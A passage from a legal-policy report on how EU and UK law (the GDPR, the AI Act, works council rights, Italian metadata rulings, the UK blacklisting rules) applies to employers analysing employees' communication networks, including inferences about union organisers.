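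A list drawn up to find union members or supporters would fall under the stricter rule on either reading. A betweenness score calculated to find overloaded staff probably would not fall under it on the narrower reading. Plans to resign, informal leadership and a low opinion of the overtime rules are not special categories, so inferences about them get only the GDPR's ordinary protection.

### Codes in place of names

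The GDPR treats de-identified data as personal data if someone could use additional information to connect them to a person. An employer that exports a file of ties between employees, with codes in place of names, can make that connection, so the file remains personal data for that employer.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data may not be personal data for an outside recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The case concerned coded comments that an EU banking authority had passed to the accountancy firm Deloitte. The authority, which could identify the commenters, still had to tell them who would receive their data. A consultant who receives a coded tie file might rely on this ruling, but the argument is weak if the file also gives each person's function, level and division.

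Höller and Wedde worry more about truly anonymous data, which the GDPR doesn't cover. In their fictional example, a company has an agreement against using personal data to monitor staff, but its owner chooses whom to dismiss using patterns of behaviour that software derives from anonymous data. The software gives low scores to people at the edge of the flow of information, who ask for advice but are seldom asked for it. It also flags sought-after employees as likely to leave when their emails become fewer and shorter.

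Höller and Wedde suggest banning the use of anonymised data to draw conclusions about individuals. The GDPR leaves a narrower gap than their story implies, because it covers applying a pattern to a particular employee, which requires that employee's data. It doesn't cover the pattern itself, which a vendor could learn at one firm and use at another.

### Fines for monitoring employees

The best-known fine was for notes that the clothing company H&M had kept on employees' private lives at a service centre in Nuremberg since at least 2014. Hunton's *Hamburg DPA Issues €35.3 Million Fine on H&M* (2020) describes "welcome-back talks" after holidays and sick leave, where managers noted employees' holiday experiences, symptoms and diagnoses. They also learned about family problems and religious beliefs in casual conversation. Up to 50 managers could read the notes.

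The Hamburg Commissioner fined H&M €35,258,707.95 in a case involving several hundred employees, according to the EDPB's *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020). The authority found that H&M had used notes of employees' personal details, alongside assessments of their work, to build profiles for decisions about their employment. This is a documented use of personal knowledge against staff, though H&M got the knowledge from conversation and not from a graph. The practice came to light in October 2019, when a security breach opened the notes to the whole company for several hours, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Fine issued against H&M for data protection violations* (2020).

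Italy has come closest to regulating the data used to build workplace graphs. In June 2024 its data protection authority, the Garante, issued guidance on email metadata. As Todisco explains in *The Privacy Guarantor's Measure of June 6, 2024*, the authority had found that many email services, especially cloud ones, collect such data by default and keep them for long periods. The data include addresses, sending times, message sizes and sometimes subject lines, much the same fields that analysts use to map ties between employees.

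The guidance treats 21 days as the normal limit for keeping these logs to run an email system. An employer that wants to keep them longer will generally need an agreement with the unions or permission from the labour inspectorate under the Workers' Statute of 1970. Three weeks of logs would be too little for Viva Insights, which looks back four weeks to calculate ties. However, the guidance covers logs on mail servers, not the sender, recipient and time stored with each message in an employee's mailbox. A firm could rebuild much of the network from that mailbox data, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR and the Statute.

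The first fine, of €50,000, followed on 29 April 2025. The Garante (2025) had inspected the Lombardy regional government on its own initiative, partly to see how it handled data about people working remotely. ADVANT Nctm's *Metadata, the Italian Data Protection Authority intervenes on the Extension* (2025) reports that the region had kept email metadata for 90 days and web browsing logs for 365 without following the procedure in the Workers' Statute or carrying out an impact assessment. DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees' email metadata privacy breach* (2025) says a company could have faced a considerably higher fine. The Garante also told the region to minimise and encrypt the metadata, restrict who could see them, and anonymise browsing logs after no more than 90 days.

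Keeping the metadata without safeguards was enough to break the law, even though the accounts of the decision give no indication that anyone in Lombardy had used it to study employees.

On 18 June 2026 the Garante fined the scooter manufacturer Piaggio for going through the contents of years of archived email to build disciplinary cases against two employees, according to PPC Land's *Italy fines Piaggio 460,000 euros over 112 emails taken from two staff* (2026). Piaggio had also failed to answer the employees' requests to confirm that their accounts were closed. In March the authority had penalised an insurer, ITAS Mutua, over its handling of individual employees' email accounts. Portolano Cavallo's *Corporate email and employee rights* (2026) accepts the broad premises of the ITAS decision but argues that it conflicts with Italian law on remote monitoring and with the authority's earlier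 guidance. If the regulator's statements are inconsistent, employers could reasonably complain that the rules are hard to follow.

### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025, that seem at first to cover much of what this report describes. One forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The other forbids sorting individuals by their biometric data to deduce such things as their political opinions or trade union membership. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or physical behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of walking.

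Neither ban covers a message graph, because both apply only to biometric data and a record of who writes to whom is not biometric. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track whether its staff are angry, but the emotion ban does not cover systems that infer emotions from written text. An employer could therefore run sentiment analysis on the same employees' chat messages, subject to the GDPR.

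Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* lists keystroke patterns (a person's typing style) among the biometric inputs and says the Act's ban also covers inferring intentions. Software that inferred from the rhythm of an employee's typing that she meant to resign would therefore probably be illegal, but the ban would not cover software that inferred it from the words she typed.

### High-risk systems and the new dates

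The AI Act classes some other systems as high-risk. These are legal, but their makers and users must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The category includes AI intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Employers will have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) list punctuality, "patterns of interaction with colleagues, and engagement with trade unions" as examples of what "behaviour" may include. If the final guidelines keep this wording, a system meant to score employees' ties would therefore be high-risk, even with a person making the final decision. A footnote adds that the classification does not determine whether the monitoring is lawful under other rules.

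The draft also leaves several ways out:

- Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. An assistant sold for search and drafting is not high-risk merely because someone could ask it who is organising. An employer that repurposes it to evaluate staff can take on the provider's duties under the Act, but a regulator would first have to learn of the change.
- Systems used purely to protect property and company assets are exempt. Tools that look for data theft by departing staff could claim this exemption, although the draft also names "employee risk profiling" as an example of monitoring behaviour.
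- Tools that help workers with their tasks, without pressing them to produce more, are exempt if they alert only the worker.

Some of the calculations in this report may not involve AI in the legal sense. Betweenness is a fixed formula, so an analyst who sorts a spreadsheet by it is probably not using an AI system, though the GDPR would still apply.

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Systems on the market before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that launches an employee-scoring tool in 2026 and makes no significant design changes could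 therefore sell it to private companies for years without meeting the requirements. Most AI products change often, however, so there will probably be disputes over which changes are significant.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) directly restricts these inferences for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. It forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process personal data to predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, including freedom of association and collective bargaining, or to infer their political opinions or trade union membership. Both rules apply whether or not the data is biometric. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It does not cover office employees such as Carla.

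### Works councils and Microsoft 365

In Germany, employees in most workplaces can elect a works council, which negotiates with the employer independently of any union. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read this to include any device capable of doing so. An employer must therefore reach an agreement with the council before introducing Microsoft 365, even if it doesn't intend to monitor anyone. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

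The works council's right depends on what the employer can see. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser, because the company had no access to what they typed. That reasoning does not cover a company-wide assistant whose prompts compliance staff can search.

Works council agreements on Microsoft 365 commonly forbid using it to monitor performance or behaviour, specify who may read its logs, and restrict analysis features. Agreements on network analysis itself seldom become public. The fictional one in Höller and Wedde's story has typical terms. It allows monitoring only in a few defined cases and bars the firm from passing personal data to other companies in the group. It fails because it controls the data but not the calculations made with it. An agreement designed for graphs could rule out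 centrality scores for individuals or require the works council's approval for each new query.

Höller and Wedde point out that a works council can't enforce an employee's own data rights, and that the result depends on the employer's willingness and the council's negotiating skill. They expected standards to vary widely between firms. But the council can act for people who would be afraid to complain under their own names, which is an advantage over the GDPR's individual rights. Certain kinds of monitoring also need works council approval in Austria and the Netherlands, but Britain has no general equivalent.

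### British rules on monitoring

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. British courts may take account of later European rulings, including C-184/20, but don't have to follow them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions, though it kept tighter limits on decisions that use special category data.

In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers. Under the guidance, employers should explain the monitoring, choose the least intrusive method that works, and usually avoid relying on consent. They should monitor covertly only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime. A secret search for union organisers would be very hard to justify by this standard.

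The European Convention on Human Rights also still binds Britain. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his messages to his brother and fiancée on an account set up for work. It did so partly because the Romanian courts had not checked whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring went, or whether the employer could have used a less intrusive method.

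### The construction blacklist

British law on lists of trade unionists grew out of the case of the Consulting Association, whose office in Droitwich the ICO raided in February 2009. The association's manager, Ian Kerr, kept files on 3,213 construction workers that recorded their union activity, safety complaints and sometimes political views. More than 40 construction companies had used the service to check job applicants. Workers spent years unable to find jobs and did not know why. Kerr was fined £5,000 for failing to register as a holder of personal data, and in 2016 major construction companies settled claims brought by hundreds of workers.

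The British government responded with regulations in 2010. They forbid compiling, using, selling or supplying a list of people who belong to unions or take part in union activities, if its purpose is to help employers discriminate against them. A worker can claim compensation at an employment tribunal.

These rules cover Kerr's files more clearly than they cover predictions. A model might rank Carla as a likely organiser although she has never joined a union or been to a meeting, and a list of such people arguably doesn't contain trade unionists. An analyst who exports a list to find overloaded staff also doesn't have the forbidden purpose when creating it. The Employment Rights Act 2025 addresses both problems. According to Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections*, it extends the rules to lists created by predictive technology, and to lists that weren't prepared in order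 to discriminate but are later used for that purpose. It also covers lists compiled by third parties.

The government expects the changes to take effect in 2027. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted in March 2026 that the government had yet to consult on the details, which could determine what counts as predictive technology. The rules concern lists of people, so they would probably not apply to a score for a whole site, like those Amazon's Atlas gives to some British warehouses.

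### Where enforcement is thin

None of the cases in this section concerned network analysis. Regulators have punished employers for storing metadata, reading mailboxes and writing down gossip, but it is still debatable how they would treat a betweenness score.

The main obstacle to enforcement is detecting violations, as it is in the United States. H&M's notes became known through a technical fault, and the Consulting Association had been operating since 1993 by the time the ICO intervened. The Lombardy inspection shows that a regulator can find unlawful storage without a complaint, but inspectors who examine retention settings won't necessarily see what an analyst did with an exported file. Employees can request their data, but an employer that had used a network score to find organisers would have a strong reason to omit the score from its reply.

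Penalties also vary widely. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Lombardy paid €50,000. In Britain, the ICO ordered Serco Leisure in February 2024 to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff at 38 sites, but did not fine the company. Ending the practice probably mattered more to those staff than a fine would have.
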